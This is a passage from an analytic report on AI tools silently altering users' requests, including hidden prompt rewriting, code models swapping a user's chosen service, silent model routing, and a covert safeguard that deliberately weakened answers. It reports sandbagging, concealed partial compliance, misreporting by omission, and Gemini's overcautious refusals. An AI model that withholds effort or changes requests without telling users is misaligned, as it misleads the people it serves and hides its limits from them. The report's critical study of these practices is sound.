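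A spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that OpenAI modified "underspecified" prompts, adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". The company would not give the magazine access to run its own tests.

The sign test worked because the added words came at the end of the prompt. It would be less reliable on DALL-E 3, where GPT-4 rewrites the whole description and could invent a slogan for the sign.

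OpenAI had told the public that a technique existed, whereas Apple had not disclosed that it had a list of blocked phrases. But OpenAI's users could not tell whether the company had changed a particular prompt, or what it had added. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that without such transparency, people will always speculate about what a company has done and how it could do better.

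### Gemini's historical figures

A more public case occurred in February 2024, three weeks after Google launched an image feature for its Gemini chatbot. Users who asked for German soldiers from the Second World War got images of racially diverse groups. Gizmodo (2024) describes pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to generate images of white people. Google paused the feature on February 22 (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

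The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

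The soldier images are closer to silent normalization than the firefighter images, because a request for German soldiers of the 1940s already indicates a good deal about who should appear. The refusals were a different fault, which users could see. Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could mean hidden instructions, further training or both, so the episode is weaker evidence about prompt rewriting than the DALL-E cases.

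People caught the error quickly because most know roughly what a German soldier looked like. They would have had more trouble spotting a similar error in a picture of a medieval guild or a 1920s cricket club.

### From Gemini to federal contracts

In July 2025, *Executive Order 14319* (Trump, 2025) directed US agencies to buy only large language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order's first example is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links the order to Gemini and to Meta's Imagine, which had drawn criticism for similar pictures of the Founding Fathers.

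The neutrality principle is partly a disclosure rule. It bars developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

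The word "intentionally" covers a chosen standard, such as an instruction to vary the race of the people in a picture, but doesn't obviously cover an inherited one, such as a model's tendency to draw executives as white men. An agency might still object to that tendency under the truth-seeking principle. The order describes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" as part of an ideology that threatens reliable AI. Companies that correct a skew in their training data would say they are making the output more accurate.

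The order also fits image generators awkwardly, even though they inspired it, because it defines a large language model as one that produces natural-language responses. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the memo implementing the order, Vought (2025) tells agencies to apply the memo's guidance to image tools "where practicable". Agencies must ask every language model vendor for basic documents, including an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report problems. They may also ask for system prompts, but the memo doesn't require them to. An agency could therefore buy a prompt-rewriting tool without seeing its rewriting instructions.

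Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter with the same title as Vought's memo. The letter includes a mandatory contract clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles". Vendors that break the rules can lose their contracts. The department's management and operating contracts are exempt for now because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

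### The case for correcting skewed pictures

Pictures would still be skewed if image generators left prompts alone. OpenAI found that DALL-E 3 tended by default to show people who looked white, female and young, and to reflect a Western point of view. When Baum and Villasenor asked it for "a successful person" 20 times, every picture showed someone who appeared to be a young white man.

A model that usually draws the most typical example can turn a majority in its training pictures into near-uniform output, as translation systems do with the formal "you". Someone illustrating a careers leaflet would then have to know about the skew and word the prompt to counter it, while anyone happy with the default would have nothing to do. When the user hasn't specified who to draw, the developer has good reason to vary the results.

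The correction is still a choice and can be a poor one. Weights based on the world's population suit a prompt for a generic firefighter better than a prompt for a firefighter in Reykjavik. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its approach might not match the makeup of "every, or even any, specific culture". It also wrote that automatic rewriting can change a prompt's meaning and may conflict with what the user wants.

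Rewriting was also unreliable as a correction. Baum and Villasenor found that "a group of rich people" seemed to trigger a request for diversity, while "rich people" did not. Even with the longer phrase, slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed a diverse group. OpenAI's internal score for how well the system followed its guidelines was 60.8 with the original instructions and 64.0 with improved ones. A second rewriting step raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched with only the improved instructions because of trade-offs with speed, performance and user experience.

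None of this justifies secrecy. A tool could vary the people in its pictures and notify the user. The illustrator of a history book could then ask for an exception, and the designer of the careers leaflet could leave the setting on. Secrecy is easier to justify for rules against abuse, because people who want fake pictures of a politician could use the exact rule to get around it. Even then, the tool could notify users that it doesn't draw real people while keeping its blocklist private.

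### An experiment with 1,893 people

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) measured the average effect of rewriting prompts on a task with a clear goal. In December 2023, each participant saw one of 15 target images, such as a photograph of a woman in a surgical mask holding a basket of groceries. Participants had 25 minutes and at least ten attempts to reproduce the image by writing prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top 20%. The final analysis covered 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

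The researchers randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its usual hidden rewriting by GPT-4, or DALL-E 3 with an instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. Participants didn't know which model they had or that anything might rewrite their prompts.

To score the results, the researchers used CLIP, a neural network that turns a picture's content and appearance into a vector, and calculated the cosine similarity between each picture and the target. Because the same prompt produces a different picture each time, the researchers generated ten pictures per prompt and averaged their scores:

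prompt score = (similarity of picture 1 to target + … + similarity of picture 10 to target) / 10

| Model | Average gain over DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, told to leave prompts alone | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 with the usual rewriting | 0.0069 |

Rewriting erased 58% of the gain (1 − 0.0069 / 0.0164), with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 76%. The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed what the participant meant. A second similarity measure, designed to match human judgments more closely, supported the main findings.

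Hidden rewriting may do part of its damage by interfering with how people learn to write prompts. Participants with the less altered version of DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of DALL-E 2 users. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the model, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. The better model alone raised the score by 0.0084, about half of the full gain, and the rest came from people adapting their prompts to it. Adapting is harder when a hidden program rewrites each attempt. A participant who changes "red basket" to "red plastic basket" and gets a worse picture can't tell whether her change or GPT-4's caused it. The experiment didn't isolate this effect, but the gain with rewriting (0.0069) was no larger than the gain from prompts written for DALL-E 2.

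Rewriting is likely to do badly when the task is to reproduce an image exactly. The participant is trying to match a particular picture, and GPT-4, which can't see it, invents details that are probably wrong. Someone who wants an attractive birthday card and types "cat with balloons" might welcome the added details. Jahani and colleagues write that automated prompting isn't inherently counterproductive, and they attribute the trouble in their task to mismatched goals. The 58% is also a share of a modest gain, since DALL-E 3's full advantage was only about 0.19 standard deviations.

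On the other hand, the experiment may have understated the loss, because it compared heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting rather than with none. OpenAI offered no way to turn the rewriting off, so the researchers added a hidden line ending "just use it AS IS" to the comparison prompts. GPT-4 still modified 59% of them. On a scale where 100 means identical wording, the prompts sent to DALL-E 3 averaged 77 with the added line and 44 without it. The experiment also can't show how much the secrecy contributed to the loss, because no group saw its rewritten prompts.

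### What current tools disclose

OpenAI still rewrites image prompts in 2026, and it tells developers so. Its guide *Image generation* says that developers' software can request a picture by calling an image model directly or by going through a chat model that uses image generation as a tool. In the second case, the chat model "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance". The guide lists options such as size, quality and file format, but none that turns the revision off.

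The software receives the new wording in a field called `revised_prompt`. In the guide's example, the request is for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, although the original was ambiguous about which animal wore it, and adds "a warm, heartwarming style", which wasn't in the request. OpenAI's *Images*, the reference for direct requests, also lists `revised_prompt` as an optional field. Microsoft returned the same field for DALL-E 3 until it retired the model in March 2026. Customers couldn't turn off that model's rewriting.

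The field lets users object to particular changes. *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, complains about the rewriting and quotes instructions much like those The Decoder published.

Ordinary users may not see the revised prompt, because the field containing it goes to the software rather than to them. If a greeting-card app built on OpenAI's models doesn't display the field, the customer sees only the card, and the change doesn't count as disclosed to them. OpenAI's developer documentation doesn't require apps to show the revised prompt, and it doesn't cover what people see in ChatGPT itself.

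Users who can read the revised prompt learn only how the wording changed. All 20 of Baum and Villasenor's rewritten prompts for "a successful person" left out ethnicity, gender and age, so a user who checked them would not have seen the tendency to draw a young white man, which came from the image model.

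## Getting a different service or model from the one requested

It can be hard to tell whether rewriting an image prompt has replaced something the user asked for, because the prompt leaves much unsaid. It is easier to tell when the user has chosen a named product. AI tools have substituted other products for a speech service that a programmer's code already used and for a chat model that a subscriber had picked from a menu.

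### A bug fix that changed the supplier

A researcher was writing a program to control smart-home devices by voice. It used Dragonfly, an open-source framework, with speech recognition software that cost their organization nothing extra. Some lines were missing, so the researcher asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug the code. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. Given the same request, GPT-3.5 added the missing lines and kept Dragonfly.

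To find out how often this happens, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (*The Invisible Hand*, 2025) collected 30 programming scenarios that usually need an outside service, such as translation or payment processing, and found at least five services for each. They also surveyed 39 developers to choose six common types of request. One asked for new code, and the other five supplied existing Python code and asked the model to debug it, translate it into Java, add tests, add a feature or remove lines that did nothing.

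GPT-4o wrote the existing code, using a specified service each time. The researchers' software then deleted lines at random to create bugs, or inserted useless loops. The researchers sent the 17,014 prompts in the finished dataset to seven models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V2.5.

The models replaced the service in 11,582 of 571,057 answers to prompts with existing code, or about 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 3.9%, and DeepSeek and Llama had the lowest, at 1.4%. Debugging and translation into Java caused the most replacements, because models often restructure code for those tasks. The rate was only 0.3% for requests to add tests or a feature.

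A 2% rate matters more to someone who uses these tools all day. If each request had an independent 2% chance of a replacement, a programmer who made 50 requests would have a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). At 0.3%, the chance would be 14%. All seven models are now obsolete, so these figures don't show how often current models make such replacements.

The replacements favored some companies over others, as the definition of silent normalization requires. Google supplied 14.9% of the new services, more than any other company. Microsoft had the most services replaced, at 11.5% of the total. In the 15 scenarios where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all had a suitable product, Microsoft supplied less than 1% of the replacements. But those replacements came from more than 100 providers, and some were free Python libraries that replaced paid services.

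Some of the paper's examples are also less clear-cut than the Dragonfly case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced IBM's translation service with Google's when asked to fix a bug. The prompt described an app that listens to speech, but the supplied code read typed text, so Claude may have been trying to make the code match the description. GPT-4o removed a Google Cloud service from an image-compression program and kept the Python library that already saved the compressed file. The researchers identified replacements from the code alone and did not report how often a model's explanation mentioned the switch, so some of the 11,582 changes may have been disclosed.

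### Telling the model to keep the service

Zhang and colleagues tested whether users could prevent replacements by adding an instruction to their prompts. They used 200 prompts with existing code and aimed for half to be ones that had already caused a replacement, so the replacement rate without an added instruction was about 30%, not 2%. The table shows results averaged across the seven models.

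| Added instruction | Answers that replaced the service |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Use this company's named service | 10.0% |
| Do not change the service in the code | 19.9% |
| Think step by step | 26.8% |
| Treat groups equally and avoid stereotypes | 41.3% |
| Answer from a fair and objective perspective | 43.6% |
| Answer quickly | 43.7% |

Naming the service worked best, but results still ranged from 3.3% for Llama to 15.4% for GPT-3.5. These failures are the study's strongest evidence of replacement, because the service appeared in both the code and the instructions. The choice of prompts may make the successful instructions look somewhat more effective than they are, since a prompt chosen because it caused a replacement once may not do so again.

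General appeals to fairness raised the substitution rate. The reason is unclear, and it may have little to do with fairness, because asking for a quick answer raised the rate just as much. A programmer who wants to keep Dragonfly would apparently do better to say so than to ask the model to be unbiased.

### When the user names no supplier

The sixth type of request, for new code, left the choice of service to the model. Zhang and colleagues measured how unevenly the models chose with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. With n providers, sorted from least used to most used, and xᵢ as the number of times the model used provider i, the index is

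Gini = Σ (2i − n − 1) × xᵢ / (n × Σ xᵢ)

The index is 0 when the model uses every provider equally and approaches 1 when one provider out of many gets all the use. If one of ten providers gets 91 uses out of 100 and the others get one each, the index is 0.81. The median in the study was 0.80. DeepSeek used Google in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs.

This is a default, not silent normalization, because the user had not picked a company. Asking for five versions with different services was the only instruction that helped much. It lowered the index by about 0.10 but produced five times as much code to read.

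A default can still favor the company that made the model. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, call this vertical integration bias. They wrote 20 scenarios in which several companies offered comparable services, and tested ten models tied to Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba. As controls, they used DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast, whose developers had no known ties to those companies' services. They defined the bias as

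bias = model's use of its own company's services − average use of those services by the controls

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its direct answers, compared with 28.2% for the controls, a bias of 18.8 percentage points. Subtracting the controls' rate removes much of the effect of a service's general popularity, which Zhang and colleagues' index could not do.

The researchers tested the models on direct coding, where the model answered a single prompt, and on agentic coding, where it worked through a project in several steps, using tools to create ten files. They tested three of the ten models only on direct coding.

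| Model | Company | Bias in direct coding (points) | Bias in agentic coding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI/Microsoft | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI/Microsoft | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | – |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
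| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | – |

In direct coding, six models significantly favored their own company and two significantly disfavored it. All seven models tested as agents favored their own company. Project size doesn't fully explain the increase in favoritism among agents. When Nova Pro wrote all ten files in a single response, it used Amazon for 23% of the core files, compared with 70% when it worked as an agent. The difference was also large for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but small for GPT-5.4 Mini.

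One follow-up experiment tested something closer to replacing a user's choice. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nova Pro a first file that used services from Google, Amazon or Microsoft/OpenAI. The models then wrote three closely related files, such as code to read messages that the first file had sent. In these, the models kept the same company 89% of the time when it was their own and 83% when it was a competitor. For later files with unrelated jobs, such as translation, the figures were 78% and 50%. When the models dropped a competitor in those later files, they switched to their own company about three-quarters of the time.

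The models left the user's first file unchanged, and a user who chooses Amazon for messaging can still use another company for translation. The gap for unrelated files is therefore mostly a biased default. Switching services among related files is more serious, because a program that sends messages through one company's service normally can't collect them from another's. But the gap for related files was only about six points, and models sometimes switched away from their own company's services too.

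### Intent or training data

Neither study shows that Google taught Gemini to promote Google's services, and Catal and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of intent. DeepSeek promoted Google's speech recognition almost every time, though it has no obvious reason to. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Amazon's services much less than the controls did, which is hard to reconcile with a company-wide policy of favoring those services.

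Training data is a more likely explanation for much of the pattern. Models are trained on more examples of popular tools and may write better code with them. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2026) found a substantial performance gap between mainstream languages and frameworks and less popular ones. A company may also have many good examples of its own services to train on, so its model could favor those services without anyone planning it.

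Popularity doesn't fully explain the models' choices, though. Zhang and colleagues cite a market report that gave Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. In the models' programs for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was above 30%, but Microsoft's was only 2%. But market share is a rough guide to what is in the models' training data, and many of Microsoft's customers may write in C#, while the test used Python.

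Asking a model which company it prefers doesn't settle whether the standard was inherited or chosen. When Zhang and colleagues had models rank the providers for each task, the rankings matched the models' actual use of those providers to a statistically significant degree in only about 8% of cases. The available evidence mostly suggests that the standard was inherited, but a chosen one could produce the same code. The cause makes little difference to a programmer who receives an unexpected bill from Google.

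### ChatGPT's safety routing

The developer's role is much clearer with chat models. In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers noticed that it sometimes answered with a different model from the one they had selected. The Decoder reported that users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which often answered emotional or personal messages, even harmless ones. Questions about the model's own persona or awareness also triggered the switch. A second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", seemed to handle potentially illegal requests. ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models.

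In a response reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system that could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system chose a model for each message, and any switch was temporary. Turley compared it to the routing that already sent difficult questions to a reasoning model, and added that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked."

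That is weak notice, because users must first suspect a switch. It also works poorly when each message is routed separately. Someone who receives an oddly cautious reply and asks which model is active has sent a new message, which a different model may answer. If the answer names the model active at that moment, it doesn't reveal which model wrote the earlier reply.

Paying subscribers were especially angry. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". Users could not turn the routing off at the time. Other users objected that OpenAI was subjecting adults to protections suited to children.

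OpenAI had serious reasons for the system. According to The Decoder, an update to GPT-4o in spring 2025 had made it more flattering and led it to affirm destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. OpenAI reversed the update, but some people had become strongly attached to the model. Earlier in September, the company had announced that it would route conversations showing "acute distress" to models better suited to them, but Turley's description covered a much wider range of conversations.

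The routing was silent normalization for subscribers who had selected GPT-4o, because OpenAI replaced their choice with a model it preferred. For users who had let ChatGPT choose the model, it was only a default. The September announcement does not change this, because it disclosed that routing existed but not when it had happened to a particular user.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but with extra safeguards. Automated classifiers checked each request, and those flagged for cybersecurity or biology went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. According to a launch statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of early sessions involved no switch.

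Requests about developing frontier AI models were handled differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, the safety document published with the model. The card said the safeguard for these requests would "not be visible to the user" and would not switch models. Instead, Anthropic would make Fable less effective by altering the prompt, as image generators do, by adding a "steering vector" to the model's internal calculations to push its behavior in a chosen direction, or by adjusting the model with a small amount of extra training.

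The user would therefore get a deliberately weaker answer from the model they had selected. This partial compliance is harder to detect than a switch to another model because even an accurate model label would not show the weakening. Anthropic expected the practice to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers who might build similarly risky systems without adequate protections. It also noted that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Critics saw a commercial motive. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

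Within two days, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it must be robust, which takes time. According to the company, an invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let it launch quickly with very few false alarms. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false alarms as a result of the change. But a researcher wrongly affected by a hidden safeguard can't tell that there is anything to report.

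### How Anthropic tells users now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on June 11, describes a new arrangement in which requests about frontier AI development trigger the same kind of fallback as the others. In Anthropic's own apps, the user learns which model handled the request.

The company's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2. A notice explains the switch, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with an Opus model until the user changes it back. According to the page, the classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so something the user never typed can cause a switch.

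Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to another model themselves. In this report's terms, automatic switching, the default, is a disclosed change, and pausing is an open refusal. Requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning are refused under either setting.

| Safeguard | Who answers | What the user learns in the chat |
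|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT safety routing, September 2025 | A different model, for that message | The active model's name, if they ask |
| Fable 5's first safeguard on AI development | Fable 5, made less effective | Nothing |
| Fable 5's current fallback in Anthropic's apps | An Opus model | That the model switched, and which one answered |

People who use Fable through another company's software depend on that company to pass this information on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, explains that a blocked request normally returns a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "frontier_llm". Developers can choose to have another model answer instead. The response then names that model and marks where the switch occurred.

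After a switch, the system may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies still name the model but don't include the marker. An app that alerts users only when the marker appears would flag the first switched reply but miss the later ones.

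## Silent normalization compared with open refusal

A tool that won't carry out a request exactly as written can still tell the user, as Anthropic's apps now do when they switch a Fable user to another model. The choice between telling the user and staying silent also arises within a single reply, when one model does most of what the user asked but leaves something out.

### Five replies to a request for a roommate advertisement

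OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, has used the example of a roommate advertisement that excludes people of a particular race. In the recommended reply, the model tells the user that it can't include the exclusion and then drafts the rest. Suppose the user has also given the rent, the location and a ban on smoking. The possible replies then range from writing the advertisement with every detail, including the exclusion, to writing none of it.

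| Reply | What the user gets | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | The advertisement, with the exclusion | There is nothing to disclose |
| Disclosed change | The advertisement, without the exclusion | That the model left it out |
| Partial compliance | The advertisement, without the exclusion | Nothing |
| Refusal with reasons | No advertisement | That the model declined, and why |
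| Bare refusal | No advertisement | That the model declined |

In OpenAI's recommended reply, the model openly refuses to write one line of the advertisement and completes the others. The silent version could contain the same draft, introduced with "Here's your advertisement". Dropping the exclusion this way is partial compliance, but replacing it with "People of all backgrounds welcome" is silent normalization, because the user gets a line the developer would prefer instead of the one they asked for.

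The silent version can do harm even if few people will sympathize with this user. The user may post the advertisement without rereading it and then turn applicants away because of their race. Those applicants will have spent an afternoon visiting a room whose advertisement said they were welcome. The user also isn't warned that the exclusion may be illegal. Neither disclosure nor silence can stop the user from typing the line back in.

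The disclosed change is also more useful than a complete refusal, since there is nothing wrong with stating the rent. It works because the objectionable part is easy to separate from the rest. If someone asks for a paragraph arguing that one race makes bad tenants, removing the objectionable part leaves the model nothing to draft.

### How people rated five kinds of reply

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate a similar range of replies. Each participant used four mock chatbots, which covered offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, they chose two topics and saw a prepared request on each, one with a harmless motive and the other with a malicious one. For example, a request for classic jokes might come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone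 who wanted to use the jokes against particular groups.

GPT-4o wrote all the replies in advance. One of the two requests received a full answer and the other received one of four weaker replies. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales right after reading it, producing 3,840 sets of ratings.

| Strategy | What the reply does | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers completely | Best |
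| Partial compliance | Gives general information and is deliberately vague, with no sign of refusal | Worse than a full answer, but by less than half as much as direct refusal |
| Refusal with reasons | Declines and explains why | Between partial compliance and direct refusal |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | Slightly worse than refusal with reasons, especially on transparency |
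| Direct refusal | Declines briefly | Worst |

The "less than half" result held for all four positive reactions in the study: helpfulness, satisfaction, willingness to use the chatbot again and transparency. Participants considered a vague answer more transparent than a direct refusal, even though the vague answer concealed that the chatbot was withholding something. Zheng and colleagues say partial compliance creates an "illusion of compliance".

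The researchers defined transparency as openness in decision-making, but participants could judge only the text in front of them. "I can't answer that" doesn't explain how the chatbot reached its decision, while several friendly sentences on the right topic look open. The ratings therefore measured how transparent a reply seemed, which in this case was a poor guide to how much it disclosed.

Participants' assigned motives had very little effect on the ratings overall. The ratings depended most on whether the reply matched participants' expectations. Participants also preferred full answers when playing someone with a malicious motive, a preference the researchers call concerning.

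Zheng and colleagues then tested nine language models, which used partial compliance less often than other ways of declining. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial compliance last. The researchers conclude that developers are neglecting a strategy that is safe and pleasant for users.

### What the ratings leave out

Partial compliance may appeal to people because they can't see what the chatbot withheld. Suppose a woman asks who owns the neglected building next door, and a chatbot that is cautious about privacy replies that ownership information is often public and that local authorities may be able to help. She might rate this reply highly, then learn a few days and two phone calls later that the chatbot could have named an online register. Participants in the experiment had no practical need for the answers, so they never discovered a missing detail this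 way or had to deal with the consequences.

The experiment also lacked a reply that gave the same general information as partial compliance and added a sentence such as "I've left out the specific steps". Redirection comes closest, but it offers information on a related topic, so it differs from partial compliance in content as well as openness. Participants may have preferred partial compliance because it gave them more information about what they had asked, because it didn't contain the word "can't", or both.

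Adding that reply would be an easy way to find out. If people rated it as highly as the silent version, developers would not need the silence. If they rated it much lower, the difference would show how much of the silent version's appeal came from people not knowing. Neither result would be a good argument for silently withholding information.

Preferences are also an incomplete guide to what a chatbot should do. If they were the only consideration, the study would support full compliance with malicious requests. It does not advocate that, so it already accepts that some popular replies are wrong for other reasons. Misleading the user could be one of those reasons.

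A better argument for vagueness comes from ordinary manners, but it depends on the listener recognizing the hint. Zheng and colleagues cite research on politeness in which people use indirect answers to spare each other's feelings. A coworker who replies "I'll see what I can do" may be refusing, and both people often know it. A user who believes a vague answer is the best the chatbot can offer has missed the hint.

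The study gives good evidence that people dislike curt refusals, and earlier work by Wester and colleagues in 2024 supports this. The study gives weaker evidence about how much people would like each alternative in real use, because participants read single prewritten replies, could not ask a follow-up question and may not always have stayed in their assigned roles.

### Training models on the safety of the answer

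Older safety training pushed models to judge whether a request was dangerous and then either answer it or refuse. This works badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A cautious model refuses to help a parent sorting out a cupboard, while a permissive one may answer a malicious user in full.

In 2025 OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, which scores the safety of the model's output instead of forcing that choice. The parent can learn which products to keep apart without getting a recipe. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the idea as meeting users' underlying needs without providing harmful details. That September, OpenAI made safe completion the refusal style in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the change should make replies near safety limits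 "more helpful and transparent".

The method naturally leads to helpful responses, but not necessarily transparent ones. A vague paragraph is as safe as the same paragraph with a note about what is missing, so whether training favors the note depends on how much weight the people or models scoring the responses give it.

A simplified example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a grader gives each reply a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

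reward = safety × helpfulness

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General answer, with no mention of the omission | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The same general answer, with a note about the omission | 1 | 0.6 + d | 0.6 + d |

All of these numbers are invented, and d is the amount the note adds to or takes from the grader's score. It is positive if the grader appreciates candor and negative if the grader finds the note annoying or thinks it makes the answer sound incomplete. Small differences in reward matter under the training formula used earlier, which multiplies a reply's probability by exp(reward / β). If the two general answers start out equally likely, β is 0.1 and d is −0.05, the silent version ends up with about 62% of their combined probability. If d is +0.05, the version with the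 note ends up with that share.

Safe-completion training could therefore produce either disclosed changes or partial compliance, depending on what else the grader rewards. Existing reward models gave partial compliance low scores, which suggests that graders don't automatically reward silence. But Zheng and colleagues tested five public reward models and GPT-4o as a judge, not the graders that OpenAI used for safe completion. A developer who followed their advice to reward partial compliance more highly would want to check that the reward was for the general information and not the concealment.

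### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of their models

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains a general rule that fits the roommate example. A model that can't fulfill an instruction should make that explicit and then try to follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if it has no way to proceed. The rule appears in a passage about instructions that exceed the model's abilities.

Users' instructions can also conflict with those of a higher authority. The document ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer whose app the person is using, then the user's. It tells models that they should typically ignore an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. The duty to be explicit could be read generously to cover these cases, but the sentence about ignoring instructions doesn't mention telling the user. People usually can't see the developer's instructions,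 so unless the model tells them, they have no way to learn that one of those instructions has overruled theirs.

OpenAI makes a broader commitment for ChatGPT and its other consumer products, promising "further transparency" when it significantly adapts a model's behavior, for example through hidden system messages or because of local laws. It encourages other developers to follow the same principle but doesn't require it. As with revised image prompts, what people learn may depend on whose app they are using.

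The Model Spec also has guidance against overstepping, under which a model that translates, reformats or otherwise transforms a user's text should change only the aspects the user asked it to change. An editor following this rule while fixing typos would leave the novelist's "She been finished it" alone and have no change to disclose.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On October 29 it reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and transparency as well as faithfulness to what people intend. According to the announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the revision also adjusts some default behaviors and retires most of the detailed guidance on style. Faithfulness and honesty both count against silent normalization, but a model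 has to infer how they apply to a line of dialogue or a regional spelling. That leaves more room for error than an instruction about a specific kind of edit.

These rules describe OpenAI's aims. The company acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests for measuring how well they follow it.

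Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more specific about partial help. It tells Claude not to sandbag, which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. If Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It doesn't have to give its reasons for declining, but it has to be open that it isn't helping. The constitution calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector".

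The constitution therefore permits a bare refusal, which participants in the American experiment liked least, and forbids concealed partial compliance, which they preferred to every other way of declining. This ranking is defensible because someone who receives a bare refusal knows to look elsewhere, even if she is annoyed.

A rule for the model doesn't necessarily bind the company that wrote it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with its hidden safeguard, five months after publishing the constitution. The safeguard could weaken Claude's answers from outside the model, so a researcher would have gotten much the same result as if Claude had chosen to sandbag.

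### How often models decline without refusing

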